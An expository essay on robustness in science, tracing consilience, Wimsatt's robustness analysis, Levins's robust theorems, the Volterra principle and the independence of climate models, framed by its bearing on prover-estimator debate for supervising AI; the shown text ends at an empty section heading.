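# Robustness in science, and whether scientific questions supply the stable arguments that AI debate needs

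## What is a robust conclusion, and where does the idea come from?

A scientific conclusion is robust when researchers can reach it by several routes that are at least partly independent. The evidence that the climate is warming, for example, includes rising air temperatures on land, a warming ocean, widespread melting of snow and ice, and a rising average sea level. Each of these is a line of evidence, meaning one measurement, study, model or argument that supports a conclusion by its own route. Each can also go wrong in its own way. A weather station in a growing city may read too warm, but the city's heat would not explain melting glaciers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, listed warming among its robust findings in 2007. The philosopher Markus Eronen, in *Robustness and Reality*, treats that listing as a clear instance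 of scientists justifying a belief by appealing to the variety of their evidence.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes prover-estimator debate, a method for supervising AI systems. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim too complex for a person to check into subclaims, and a second system estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win only if small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect empirical science to meet this condition, because there many uncertain pieces of evidence together settle the truth. How widely the method applies therefore depends partly on how robust scientific conclusions are.

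### From consilience to robustness

The idea of robustness is much older than the word. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traced it back to Aristotle, who valued having more than one explanation of a phenomenon, and remarked that later authors nearly always confined it to footnotes and asides. The Cambridge scholar William Whewell discussed it more fully in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*. He wrote in the 1847 edition that a hypothesis should fit the facts that prompted it and predict new facts of the same kind. He considered the evidence much stronger when the hypothesis also explains facts of a different kind, which its inventor never had in mind. Whewell called this the "consilience of inductions".

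His best examples came from astronomy and optics. Newton's inverse-square attraction explained Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances from the Sun. It also explained Kepler's other two laws, although nobody had seen a connection between them. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows and got very nearly the figure he had already calculated from the colours of thin films. Young's case is closer to what later writers mean by robustness, because two different sets of observations give a value for one quantity, whereas in Newton's case a single hypothesis explains several classes of fact.

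Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later proved false. He counted only hypotheses that fitted the new facts without adjustment, which excluded the epicycles of ancient astronomy, because astronomers kept adding to them. But one of his two main examples, the wave theory of light, turned out to be partly false. It described waves in an ether that filled all space, and physicists eventually gave up the ether while keeping much of the mathematics. The evidence from fringes and thin films did agree, but this agreement supported the wavelength far better than it supported the ether.

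The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a related point about reasoning in general, in an 1868 passage that Wimsatt used as the epigraph to his own paper. Peirce wrote that philosophy should rely more on having many different arguments than on the strength of a single one. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable can hold even if every fibre is slender, provided that the fibres are numerous and "intimately connected". Wimsatt thought the chain comparison understated the weakness of long arguments. If any step may be mistaken, an argument is weaker than its weakest step, because the risk at every other step adds to the risk at that one. The cable comparison also has a problem, because intimately connected fibres may fail together, and later accounts of robustness require something closer to separation.

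Psychologists routinely used measures, such as tests of anxiety, that they could not check against a perfect standard. As Donald Campbell put it, "we have only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests". Campbell held that every procedure has a loose and fallible connection with the thing it measures, which makes a second procedure worth having. He rejected operationalism, which avoided the problem by treating the procedure for measuring a quantity as the definition of that quantity. On that view, two procedures measure two quantities, and their agreement can confirm nothing about either. In 1959 he and Donald Fiske proposed that researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree merely because they share a method (discriminant validity).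 For example, if people who answer "yes" to everything score high on both anxiety and ambition, the correlation comes from the questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske found that very few traits and other constructs in the social sciences did well on both criteria.

Richard Feynman applied this idea to the structure of physical theory in lectures published in 1965. A "Greek" physicist starts from a few axioms and derives everything else. A "Babylonian" knows many results and the connections among them, and can start from any of them to recover the rest. Feynman compared the Babylonian kind of theory to a bridge with more members than it needs, so that if some fall out, an engineer can reconnect the rest another way. He thought physicists should work like Babylonians because they do not know which of their principles will fail. A failure may remove only one axiom under one choice of axioms but all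 of them under another, and no one can tell beforehand which choice is safer.

Wimsatt considered what happens when a theory contains mistakes. Suppose someone turns a Babylonian theory into a Greek one by removing every assumption that the others make unnecessary. The derivations grow longer, which leaves more room for error, and a result that once had several derivations may now have only one. If an assumption then turns out to be false, the results that depend on it lose their support, as do the results that depend on those, and the failure spreads until it reaches results with support from elsewhere. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, yet most theories Wimsatt knew contained contradictions and scientists went on using them without disaster. He suggested that multiple support was perhaps the best explanation, and added that as far as he knew nobody had formalised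 or simulated the process.

He took the word "robust" from the population biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 called a result a robust theorem if several models with different simplifications but a common biological assumption all lead to it. Levins summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

### Wimsatt's procedure

Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, describe Wimsatt's paper as the point of departure for all the work on robustness that followed. Its central proposal is a procedure, robustness analysis, with four steps:

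1. Analyse a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Determine how far the sameness extends and on what conditions it depends.
4. Analyse and explain the cases in which it breaks down.

Suppose one thermometer works by the expansion of mercury and another by the radiation that an object gives off. Over ordinary temperatures they agree, which is a reason to regard temperature as a property of the object and not a peculiarity of mercury. Below about minus 39 degrees Celsius they disagree because the mercury freezes.

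Without the third and fourth steps, the procedure would be little more than a count of agreeing results. Wimsatt used an example from Campbell to show how such a count can go wrong. To sharpen satellite pictures of Mars, scientists combined many images so that the random noise averaged out and the planet's fixed features became clearer. Deimos, one of the planet's two moons, was moving and never appeared twice in the same place, so the process removed it along with the noise. The scientists knew that Deimos was there and could adjust the program to bring it back. If they had not known, they would have seen nothing in the finished pictures to make them look for it.

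On Wimsatt's account, an investigator can learn even more when two instruments disagree, provided that both are aimed at the same thing. One thing cannot have two incompatible properties, so the difference must come from how each instrument interacts with it. An investigator who finds the source of the difference learns about the instruments' biases and can correct for them to improve the estimate. How well this works depends on how much the investigator already knows about the object and the equipment.

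Wimsatt listed eight kinds of case to which the procedure applies. One is agreement between the senses, as when we see and feel the edges of a table in the same place. In others, different experiments establish the same relationship, the same theorem is derived from different assumptions, or different psychological tests agree in how they rank the same people. He also included large-scale regularities that persist whatever the small-scale details, and the way engineers compare different determinations of a value to find the fault in an integrated circuit. He grouped these cases together because they share the purpose of distinguishing what is real or reliable from what is an artefact of a particular point of view, and because they all require the different ways of reaching the result to be at least partly independent.

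Agreement between separate procedures supports a conclusion because they are unlikely to go wrong and still arrive at the same answer. This reasoning requires the procedures to be independent. If they have a shared error, a flaw that makes several lines of evidence fail together, they would agree whether or not the conclusion was true. Wimsatt called this false appearance of support pseudo-robustness. He warned that even the best investigators can overlook it for a long time, and he thought that a whole class of bad inferences in science came from presuming independence on too little evidence.

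The methods need only be partly independent. Two working thermometers will give correlated readings because both respond to temperature, so, as Eronen observes, full statistical independence is too strong a requirement. Methods may also share harmless background assumptions, but they should not share one that is problematic or unconfirmed. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, require that, for someone who already knows whether the result holds, the success of one method should carry no information about the success of another. Both formulations are reasonable but hard to apply, because the scientist has to recognise a doubtful assumption that perhaps no one has yet questioned.

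Robustness is only one reason to trust a claim, so Soler and colleagues use a broader word, "solidity", for whatever makes a scientific achievement dependable. They also compare robustness with another of Wimsatt's notions, generative entrenchment. A claim is entrenched when a great deal of other work depends on it. In a diagram of support, arrows converge on a robust claim and lead outwards from an entrenched one. The two are easy to confuse because scientists are reluctant to give up either. But an entrenched claim may rest on only one line of evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, everything that depends on the claim could be wrong too.

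### Three properties with one name

The 2007 climate report defined a robust finding as one that holds under "a variety of approaches, methods, models and assumptions". That definition covers several different properties, and Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned against treating them as one. He distinguished the robustness of measurements, of derivations, and of inferences under alternative specifications from a fourth kind, which separates causal relationships from mere correlations. A good reason to value one kind may not be a reason to value another. The first three bear on how evidence supports a conclusion.

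Agreement of measurements is the core of what Eronen calls multiple accessibility. A thing is robust to the extent that scientists can detect, measure, produce or derive it, or use it to explain other things, in a variety of independent ways. Its robustness can change with time. In the late 1960s the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of cells in the retinas of cats and found three whose firing rose slowly and steadily with brightness. They had one method and three cells, and said it would be risky to declare a new type. Decades later, other researchers used staining, electrical recording and genetic knockouts to identify rare retinal cells with their own light-sensitive pigment. These were very probably the cells that Barlow and Levick had seen. The lack of robustness in 1969 was a reason for caution about the cells, but it was not evidence that they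 did not exist.

A finding can be robust without any agreement among models. Eronen's example is the spectrum of black-body radiation, the radiation from a hot object that absorbs all the light falling on it. Physicists could measure the spectrum in several independent ways before they could derive it from any theory. Max Planck then showed how to derive it.

Agreement of models, which Woodward calls derivational robustness, can also occur on its own. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, illustrates it with the Volterra principle, a result about predators and their prey: a poison that kills both in the same proportion leaves the prey more abundant and the predators less abundant. The original equations assumed that the prey have nowhere to hide. Modellers later gave the prey cover and derived the same result. They did not need to observe any animals to do this, so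 a result can hold across a whole family of models before anyone has tested it in the field. According to Lehtinen, a second experiment using a new technique adds to the evidence, but a second derivation does not change the direct support that observations give the result. Derivations can add empirical support only indirectly, for instance by showing that the result depends on the models' central assumption and not on a false one made for convenience.

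Philosophers disagree about whether agreement among models is a special case of agreement among independent methods. Kuorikoski and colleagues think it is. They regard each model as a way to determine the result, and the use of several models as a form of triangulation, the practice of combining methods whose likely errors have different sources. Eronen objects that models of the same system, with the same core assumptions, may not be separate enough to count as independent methods. He adds that models yield theorems about what follows from certain conditions, whereas measurements bear on whether some entity or property exists. His first objection is the more serious. Levins's models share a biological assumption by design, and if that assumption is false, varying the rest of the equations does not protect the conclusion from the error.

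In Woodward's terms, a result is inferentially robust if it is insensitive to changes in assumptions. Houkes and Vaesen explain in *Robust!* that this kind of robustness concerns conclusions drawn from a body of data together with a model's assumptions. The analyst changes the assumptions, though not necessarily the data, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Economists and political scientists do this routinely. According to *Robustness*, a chapter on the concept in quantitative social science, the economist Edward Leamer urged his colleagues in 1985 to vary the explanatory variables, functional forms, error assumptions and much else, but those who followed his advice varied almost only which variables they included. Much of the early work dealt with economic growth, where no one was sure which variables to include.

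If the association between schooling and economic growth stays positive in a thousand different regressions in such a study, it does not depend on which variables the analyst chose. But all the regressions may use the same national statistics, so that one error there would affect every result, and perhaps no one has derived the association from a family of theoretical models. A thousand regressions of this kind provide only one carefully examined line of evidence.

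A correct result may also lack this kind of robustness. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree with the econometricians Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez that there is no reason to expect a true econometric model's results to stay the same when the analyst adds or removes variables. If rain improves harvests and farmers spread more fertiliser in wet years, an analyst who leaves out rainfall will attribute part of the rain's effect to the fertiliser. Adding rainfall to the model changes the estimate of the fertiliser's effect, and the new estimate is better.

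## Can several false models establish a truth?

Levins proposed the robust theorem because every usable model of an ecosystem contains assumptions that its author knows to be false. He argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a faithful model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags, and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and if someone did solve them, the answer would consist of quotients of sums of products of parameters, which no one would understand. Computers have since become far more powerful, but they do not measure the parameters or make such an answer intelligible.

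Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins thought they could not maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality and made accurate short-term predictions about one species in one place. Physicists who moved into biology often gave up realism. They wrote general equations that ignored time lags and the physiological state of the animals, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They made assumptions only about whether a curve rises or falls, or which way it bends, and predicted inequalities, such as a difference between tropical and temperate species.

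Even these flexible models contain artificial assumptions, and a result may come from one of those assumptions. Levins compared the problem to reading a map. Everyone knows that distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. A biologist looking at a mathematical model may not know which of its features correspond to nature and which, like the fibres, belong only to the model. Levins's remedy was to look for robust theorems, which depend little on the details of any one model.

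### Three models of niche breadth

His main example was about the niche of a species, the range of conditions in which it can live. He asked whether an uncertain environment leads species to evolve broad niches and to become polymorphic, meaning that several distinct types persist in one population.

One model represents each type of organism by its fitness, or rate of multiplication, in two environments. On a graph with one axis for each environment, every type is a point, and a population that mixes two types lies on the straight line between their points. If the environments are similar, an intermediate type does well in both, and the best population consists of that type alone. If the environments differ by more than an individual can tolerate, the intermediate type does badly in both, and a mixture of specialists does better.

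Whether such a mixture is the best population depends on how organisms encounter the two environments. Suppose one type leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.1 in dry ones, another does the reverse, and conditions are wet 60 per cent of the time. If every individual passes through many small wet and dry patches, its fitness is the average pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂, where p is the proportion of wet patches and W₁ and W₂ are its fitness in wet and dry conditions. The wet specialist gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.24 and an even mixture gets 1.05, so specialists in the more common environment do best. If whole generations are wet or dry, growth multiplies across generations, and the average rate is W₁^p × W₂^(1−p), where p is now the proportion of wet generations. The wet specialist then gets 2^0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 0.60, and dies out, while the even mixture still gets 1.05.

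Levins's second model allows a continuous range of environments and uses the calculus of variations, which finds the best curve instead of the best number. The population has a fixed total of fitness, C, to spread across the range. P(s) is the frequency of environment s, and W(s) is the population's fitness there. When individuals meet all the environments in small patches, the population does best by putting all its fitness into the most common one. When the environment varies over time, the population does best by maximising the average of log W(s). The solution is W(s) = C × P(s), so fitness in each environment is proportional to that environment's frequency. A more variable environment makes this curve flatter and the niche broader.

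Both models identify the best population but do not show that evolution can produce it. Levins's third model therefore adds inheritance through one gene with two variants. Because parents pass on the variants separately, some mixtures of the three possible genotypes cannot occur in a population. In a finely patchy environment, both variants persist only if individuals with one of each have the highest average fitness. In an uncertain environment, a mixed population can be best even without that advantage if the environment varies enough.

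All three models support the theorem that uncertainty broadens niches, whereas environments that are diverse but certain favour specialists. Levins pointed out how much the fitness-set and calculus models differ. The first has two distinct environments and allows a type to do fairly well in both, while the second has a continuum and treats fitness in one environment as useless in every other. But all three models use the rule that, in an uncertain environment, selection favours the highest average logarithm of fitness. This rule follows if growth multiplies across generations, but comparing the models cannot test it.

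Later research, including a 1987 paper on bet-hedging by Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann, cast doubt on whether Levins's theorem is robust. Modellers can vary only the assumptions they think to vary, and another biologist may later think of one that matters.

Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test. The logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, describes a population of size x that grows at rate r when it is small and levels off at a ceiling K. Levins wrote that the equation implies that a high rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. The biologist Egbert Leigh had obtained the same result from a system of many predators and prey with no ceiling. Levins found that the models agreed because in both, a high r makes a population grow faster when it is small but also crash faster when it is too large, although nobody had meant r to include the speed of a crash.

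A small change to the logistic equation reverses the result. If outside predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time, the equation gains a term −px, and the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a population with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 0.5 settles at 800. Levins concluded that the proposition was interesting but fragile, and that no one could assert it as a biological fact. Two rather different models had agreed because they shared an assumption that neither author had intended.

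### What agreement can prove

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober thought that this weakness affected the whole method. Their paper *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) distinguishes three situations. If scientists know that one of the models is true, and every model implies a result, then the result is true. If they know that all the models are false, their agreement does not establish the result, because false premises can imply false conclusions. If they do not know whether any model is true, the result remains unproved. In the last two situations, the agreement may result only from what the models have in common. For example, if fish are leaving a population, a dozen models that all omit migration may agree on how fast it will recover from overfishing and all be wrong.

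Levins replied in the same year. In Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, he objected that the critics had treated each model as a single statement, true or false, when most scientific models are partly true and partly false. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it may hold in some cases. If C with V₁ implies the result R, and C with V₂ implies R, and so on, then

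C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R.

If the list of variable parts covers every admissible alternative, one of those parts must hold, so C alone implies R. If the list covers only a wide range of alternatives, a biologist may still conclude that C usually implies R. Levins admitted that this was not very exciting as a mathematical theorem, but thought it might be good biology.

The reply is logically correct, but it shows only that R is true if C is true and the list of alternatives includes the right one. Levins accepted both conditions. He denied that the method could reach the truth without observation, because observation guides the choice of the core and of plausible variable parts, and later tests the predictions. His position is therefore closer to that of his critics than the tone of the exchange suggests. Orzack and Sober allow that a result is safe if one of the models is true,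 which is the case when Levins's core is true and his list contains the right alternative. They still disagree with him about how useful the method is when no one can know whether those conditions hold.

### The Volterra principle

In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg turned Levins's practice into a procedure. The modeller finds a result that a group of models share, then looks for the structure they have in common. The modeller next states that, other things being equal, the result follows if that structure is present. Finally, the modeller investigates the conditions under which the structure is present but the result does not follow.

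The standard example is the Volterra principle. In the Adriatic Sea, predatory fish had become more abundant during the First World War, when there was less fishing. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with equations that the American scientist Alfred Lotka had also developed. In the notation of Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, they are

dV/dt = rV − aVP

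dP/dt = abVP − mP

where V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey grow at rate r when no predators are present, a measures how readily a predator catches prey, b is the rate at which predators convert prey into new predators, and m is the predators' death rate.

The predators hold steady when abV = m, so the equilibrium number of prey is m/(ab). It depends on how fast predators die because there must be just enough prey for the predators to replace their dead. The prey hold steady when r = aP, so the equilibrium number of predators is r/a, which depends on how fast the prey multiply. In this model the populations usually circle around the equilibrium without settling there, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the prey equation by V shows that the logarithm of V changes at the rate r − aP. The logarithm returns to its starting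 value after a full cycle, so the average of aP equals r.

A poison or fishing fleet that removes both species at rate d lowers the prey's growth rate to r − d and raises the predators' death rate to m + d. The average populations become (m + d)/(ab) prey and (r − d)/a predators. If r = 0.5, a = 0.01, b = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the averages are 150 prey and 50 predators when d = 0, and 200 prey and 40 predators when d = 0.1. Prey increase even though the poison kills some of them, because the predators die faster and need more prey to sustain them, and as the predators become fewer, more prey escape.

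Some of the model's assumptions are obviously false, such as that prey would multiply forever if nothing ate them. If the modeller caps the prey population at 600, the poison still raises the prey from 150 to 200, and the predators fall from about 38 to 23. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguished three kinds of change that a result may survive: changes to the model's numbers (parameter robustness), to its form, such as adding a cap (structural robustness), and to the kind of model used (representational robustness). To test representational robustness, they built two models that follow individual animals instead of species totals. They found that the Volterra principle survived all three kinds of change.

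Weisberg's last step is to look for conditions that break the connection, and competition among predators is one. The shared structure is negative coupling, meaning that more predators reduce the growth of the prey and more prey increase the growth of the predators. Suppose that competition makes each additional predator raise the predators' death rate by q. The equilibrium number of prey becomes (m + qP)/(ab). If q is 0.02 and the other values are as before, without the ceiling, the poison reduces the predators from 50 to 40 and the prey from 650 to 600, because the surviving predators face less competition and can live on fewer prey. The two species are still negatively coupled, so negative coupling does not by itself guarantee that prey become more abundant. There are now 15 prey for each predator instead of 13, so the weaker claim that the poison raises the share of prey still holds.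 Lehtinen likewise reports that the principle is only "somewhat robust" when modellers let the predators' growth depend on their own density.

It is also unclear how many separate derivations there are. In *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017), the philosopher Tim Räz argued that the result comes from one general model rather than several independent ones. In that model, the principle holds whenever average abundances coincide with the equilibrium. This strengthens the mathematics, because one proof now covers many cases and gives a condition under which the result holds. But the cases it covers now count as one piece of evidence rather than several. The models of individual animals may remain separate, since Harris notes that models built in different frameworks often cannot be special cases of a single general model.

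### Does agreement confirm anything about the world?

Robustness analysis is common outside ecology. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen mention physicists who vary the equations for turbulence and social scientists who vary the rules for moving house in models of segregation. Philosophers disagree about whether such work can make a claim about the world more probable or only helps modellers understand their models.

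Kuorikoski and colleagues, who see the use of several models as a form of triangulation, defend a version of the more ambitious view. They distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes of interest, from two kinds of falsehood. A "Galilean" assumption leaves out a disturbing factor, such as limited food for the prey, which a modeller can in principle put back. A tractability assumption, such as that a predator's catch rises in exact proportion to the number of prey, serves only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when the modeller changes a tractability assumption, it was probably an artefact. If it survives many such changes, and there is no reason to expect the different falsehoods to cause the same error, they conclude that confidence in the result should rise. They add that this is "not a straightforward confirmation procedure", as Lehtinen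 reports in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied that modellers can usually vary only some of their false assumptions, and that claims about the independence of the rest "have been greatly exaggerated". Harris argued that this difficulty is one of principle, rather than a practical one that better modelling would reduce.

Harris compares the models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to be faulty in the same way. If the person really weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because the weight causes the readings. But if prey in the sea really do increase after a poisoning, that does not cause the equations of a predator–prey model to imply the increase. Agreement among several models with different false assumptions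 would therefore still be a coincidence, unless someone can also explain why these models are suited to the question.

Kuorikoski and colleagues' argument requires the models' results to be independent of each other once we know whether the conclusion is true. Readings from different scales are independent in this way. If someone knows their true weight, one accurate reading gives them no reason to change what they expect the next scale to show. Now suppose an ecologist knows that prey increased after a poisoning but does not know why. If one model with negative coupling implies the increase, the ecologist has a new reason to expect another model with negative coupling to imply it too, so the two results are not independent.

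Harris then considered a better version of the argument, in which the ecologist already knows that the increase depends on negative coupling and asks whether the models' results are independent given that knowledge. This version also fails if the models share other false assumptions, as they nearly always do. It may fail even if they share none. Suppose two models use different formulas for the predators' catch, and at most one formula is adequate. If the first model gives the right result, its formula seems more likely to be the adequate one, so the ecologist has a reason to think the second model is less likely to give the right result.

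These arguments show that models, unlike separate bathroom scales, do not provide independent evidence, but dependent evidence can still be useful. Lehtinen observes that Harris's own reasoning relies on something that defenders of robustness want to establish. When one model with negative coupling yields the result, Harris expects the next to do the same because negative coupling now looks more likely to be responsible. On Lehtinen's account, confidence that a result depends on the core should rise when modellers derive it without an assumption they had thought might be necessary. If they had expected that assumption to be irrelevant, their confidence should hardly change.

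McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that such an account treats logical truths as evidence. If a set of assumptions implies a result, a perfect reasoner would already know that it does and would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen answers that modellers are not perfect reasoners. This seems right, since people learn something when they prove a theorem, but what they learn is about the connection between the core and the result. Lehtinen calls this gain non-empirical confirmation.

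Agreement can also affect empirical support, but only indirectly. Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, gives a simplified example from climate science. A climate model reproduces past temperatures and predicts future warming. Its success with the past supports the prediction only if the same assumptions produce both results. The models in the 2007 climate report also melted the Arctic summer sea ice too slowly, which might count against their prediction of warming. A second model that predicts the same warming is not enough to remove this doubt, because the assumptions the models share may be no better supported than the rest. About a quarter of the models in the 2013 report got the sea ice right. If modellers can use one of these to show that the earlier error came from assumptions the warming prediction does not need, the error no longer counts against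 the prediction, and the success with past temperatures supports it more strongly.

In this example, all the empirical support comes from the observations of temperature and ice, and comparing the models shows which assumptions those observations support. Lehtinen accepts that robustness analysis can also lower a prediction's support, if the prediction turns out to depend on the assumptions behind the failure. Lehtinen suggests that philosophers have disagreed partly because they have studied cases that differ in what the modellers already knew.

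The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defends a related view of climate models. She emphasises that scientists have varied evidence for the models' individual assumptions, so the agreement among the models' results has a basis in observation. James Justus tried to put an earlier version of her argument in terms of probability and found two difficulties. A model implies its core assumption because it contains it, but this is no evidence that the assumption is true. And two models that contradict each other cannot both be true, so the probability of a claim given both is undefined. Harris points out that both difficulties disappear if the evidence is that each model gives a certain result, rather than that each model is true. The problem of shared assumptions remains. Wendy Parker, who has studied agreement among climate models, concluded that robustness alone does not justify significantly more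 confidence in a result.

A more recent defence uses Jonah Schupbach's account, in which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods left open. Eric Winsberg applied this account to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a simulation gives a sensitivity above 2 °C. The result might be an artefact of how the simulation represents clouds, so a modeller changes that representation. If the result stays the same, the rival explanation becomes less likely.

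Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account fails when models contradict each other about the system they represent. The sensitivity of the real climate cannot by itself explain what a simulation produces. The explanation must also include the claim that both simulations are adequate for the question, and not by luck. A scientist who thinks that at most one of the two cloud schemes can be adequate must reject this explanation. A scientist who thinks the difference between the schemes is irrelevant already expects the simulations to agree, and has no rival explanation to rule out. Harris adds that being unsure which view is correct does not help, since the account fails on both.

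This last step is doubtful. A scientist who is unsure whether the choice of cloud scheme makes no difference or produced the first result can give each possibility some probability. A second simulation that agrees then counts against the idea that the choice produced the result, much as Winsberg described. But Harris's argument succeeds against anyone who is sure of either view.

Harris also suggests how agreement among models might support a conclusion even if nobody can explain why they agree. In Harris's example, an investigator knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. As more people independently name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness is among them. Similarly, a larger set of models may be more likely to include an adequate one. This argument resembles Levins's requirement that the variable parts should cover the plausible alternatives,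 and it has the same weakness. The investigator knows the witness is in the room, but a climate scientist may not know whether any existing model is adequate.

### How many separate climate models are there?

When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, there were three coupled climate models, which join a model of the atmosphere to one of the ocean. There are now 61, according to *Gazing into the flames* (2025), a guide to assessing how climate change affects landscape fires. The guide warns that these models are not fully independent. Modelling groups share ideas and code to avoid duplicating work, and their models may use the same numerical schemes or ways of representing small-scale processes. *Mutual information based weighted variance approach for uncertainty quantification of climate projections* (2023) adds that few transparent documents describe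 how the groups developed their models, which makes the shared parts hard to trace.

A simple way to allow for common ancestry is to group models by the institution that built them. *Prescreening-Based Subset Selection for Improving Predictions of Earth System Models* (2022) does this with 14 models used to predict red tides, but keeps versions with different ocean grids separate. It treats the resulting 11 groups as independent. This is only a first approximation, and it probably overstates the number of independent groups, because institutions also borrow code from one another.

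Another method compares the models' errors. If two models tend to be wrong in the same places and in the same direction, they are not independent, whatever their history. This method measures shared error directly, whereas shared structure is an unreliable guide to it. *Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles* (2016) reports that crop modelling researchers have generally not found that models with similar structures give similar results.

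Even moderate correlation between models' errors greatly reduces the value of having many models. If n models have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. For 61 models, that is just under four at a correlation of 0.25 and about two at 0.5. These correlations are illustrative, not measured from the 61 climate models. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation with 50 candidate models. Adding models improved the average rapidly when their errors were independent, but helped less and less as the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

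The formula assumes that the models were drawn at random from a population of possible models. *Perspectives on the quality of climate information for adaptation decision support* (2024) reports that statistical methods cannot reasonably assume this about climate models. It also describes a trend towards fewer, larger models, with modellers getting variety by changing each model's parameters and starting conditions. This can show whether a result depends on the values chosen, but it cannot expose a mistake in equations that all the runs share.

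It is also unclear which differences between models matter most. Harris points out that two models that differ mainly in how they treat clouds may cover more of the real uncertainty than two that differ in many unimportant ways. Clouds strongly affect how much energy the Earth absorbs and gives off, but many cloud processes are smaller than the grid cells of a global model, which are typically 50 to 100 kilometres across. Modellers must therefore choose simplified formulas for them, and if all the available formulas neglect the same process, the models may agree on a wrong figure for future warming.

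The models also share well-established mechanics and thermodynamics, which physicists have tested in many other ways. This shared physics makes the models less independent, but it is a good reason to trust their agreement that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Besides that agreement, the 2007 climate report cited separate estimates from observed climate change and from reconstructions of past climates, which were consistent with the predicted warming.

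## How much certainty does each further line of evidence add?

Each further line of evidence at best makes a conclusion several times less likely to be wrong, and at worst adds almost nothing, because it fails whenever the others do.

### Long arguments and separate routes

Wimsatt borrowed two formulas from reliability theory, which engineers use to predict how often machines break down. Suppose that a derivation has m steps, that each step fails with probability p, and that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The derivation succeeds only if every step does, so

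probability of success = (1 − p)^m.

If each step fails 1 per cent of the time, a 10-step derivation succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a 100-step derivation only 37 per cent. More careful reasoning allows longer derivations but doesn't remove the problem. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to fail than to succeed.

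Now suppose that there are m separate derivations of one result, and that any of them would be enough. The result loses all its support only if every derivation fails:

probability that all fail = p^m.

If three derivations each fail 20 per cent of the time, all three fail 0.8 per cent of the time, and a fourth like them reduces this to 0.16 per cent. Even a derivation that fails half the time halves the remaining risk.

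Real arguments combine successive steps with separate routes to the same conclusion. A single argument of 20 steps, each with a 1 per cent risk of failure, fails about 18 per cent of the time. With two separate arguments of 10 such steps, the chance that both fail is only about 0.9 per cent, although the total number of steps is the same.

The same arithmetic applies to Wimsatt's point that a failure stops spreading through a theory when it reaches a result with other support. Suppose fifty results depend on a result C, which depends on an assumption A. If A has a 10 per cent chance of being false, there is a 10 per cent chance that all fifty lose their support. If C also follows from an independent assumption B with the same chance of being false, that chance falls to 1 per cent. If A then turns out to be false, C still follows from B, but the chance returns to 10 per cent.

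Having several routes also helps scientists find mistakes. If they calculate a quantity in three ways, and only the calculation that uses A gives a different answer, they know to check A first.

Viteri and DeDeo simulated something similar. They built a network of claims from each of 48 proofs that mathematicians had written with Coq, a proof-checking program, and from each of four texts written without a computer, including Euclid's geometry. In the simulation, confidence in a claim depends both on the claims that support it and on those that follow from it. The networks contained clusters of closely linked claims, and doubt about one cluster tended not to spread to the others. Even when each step had a 1 per cent error rate, belief in most of the theorems rose above 99 per cent.

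These clusters keep doubt from spreading because few links connect them, whereas in Wimsatt's account the damage stops at a claim that has support from elsewhere. The simulation also measures how confident a reader would become, not whether the proof is correct. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a logical error might inspire the same confidence.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

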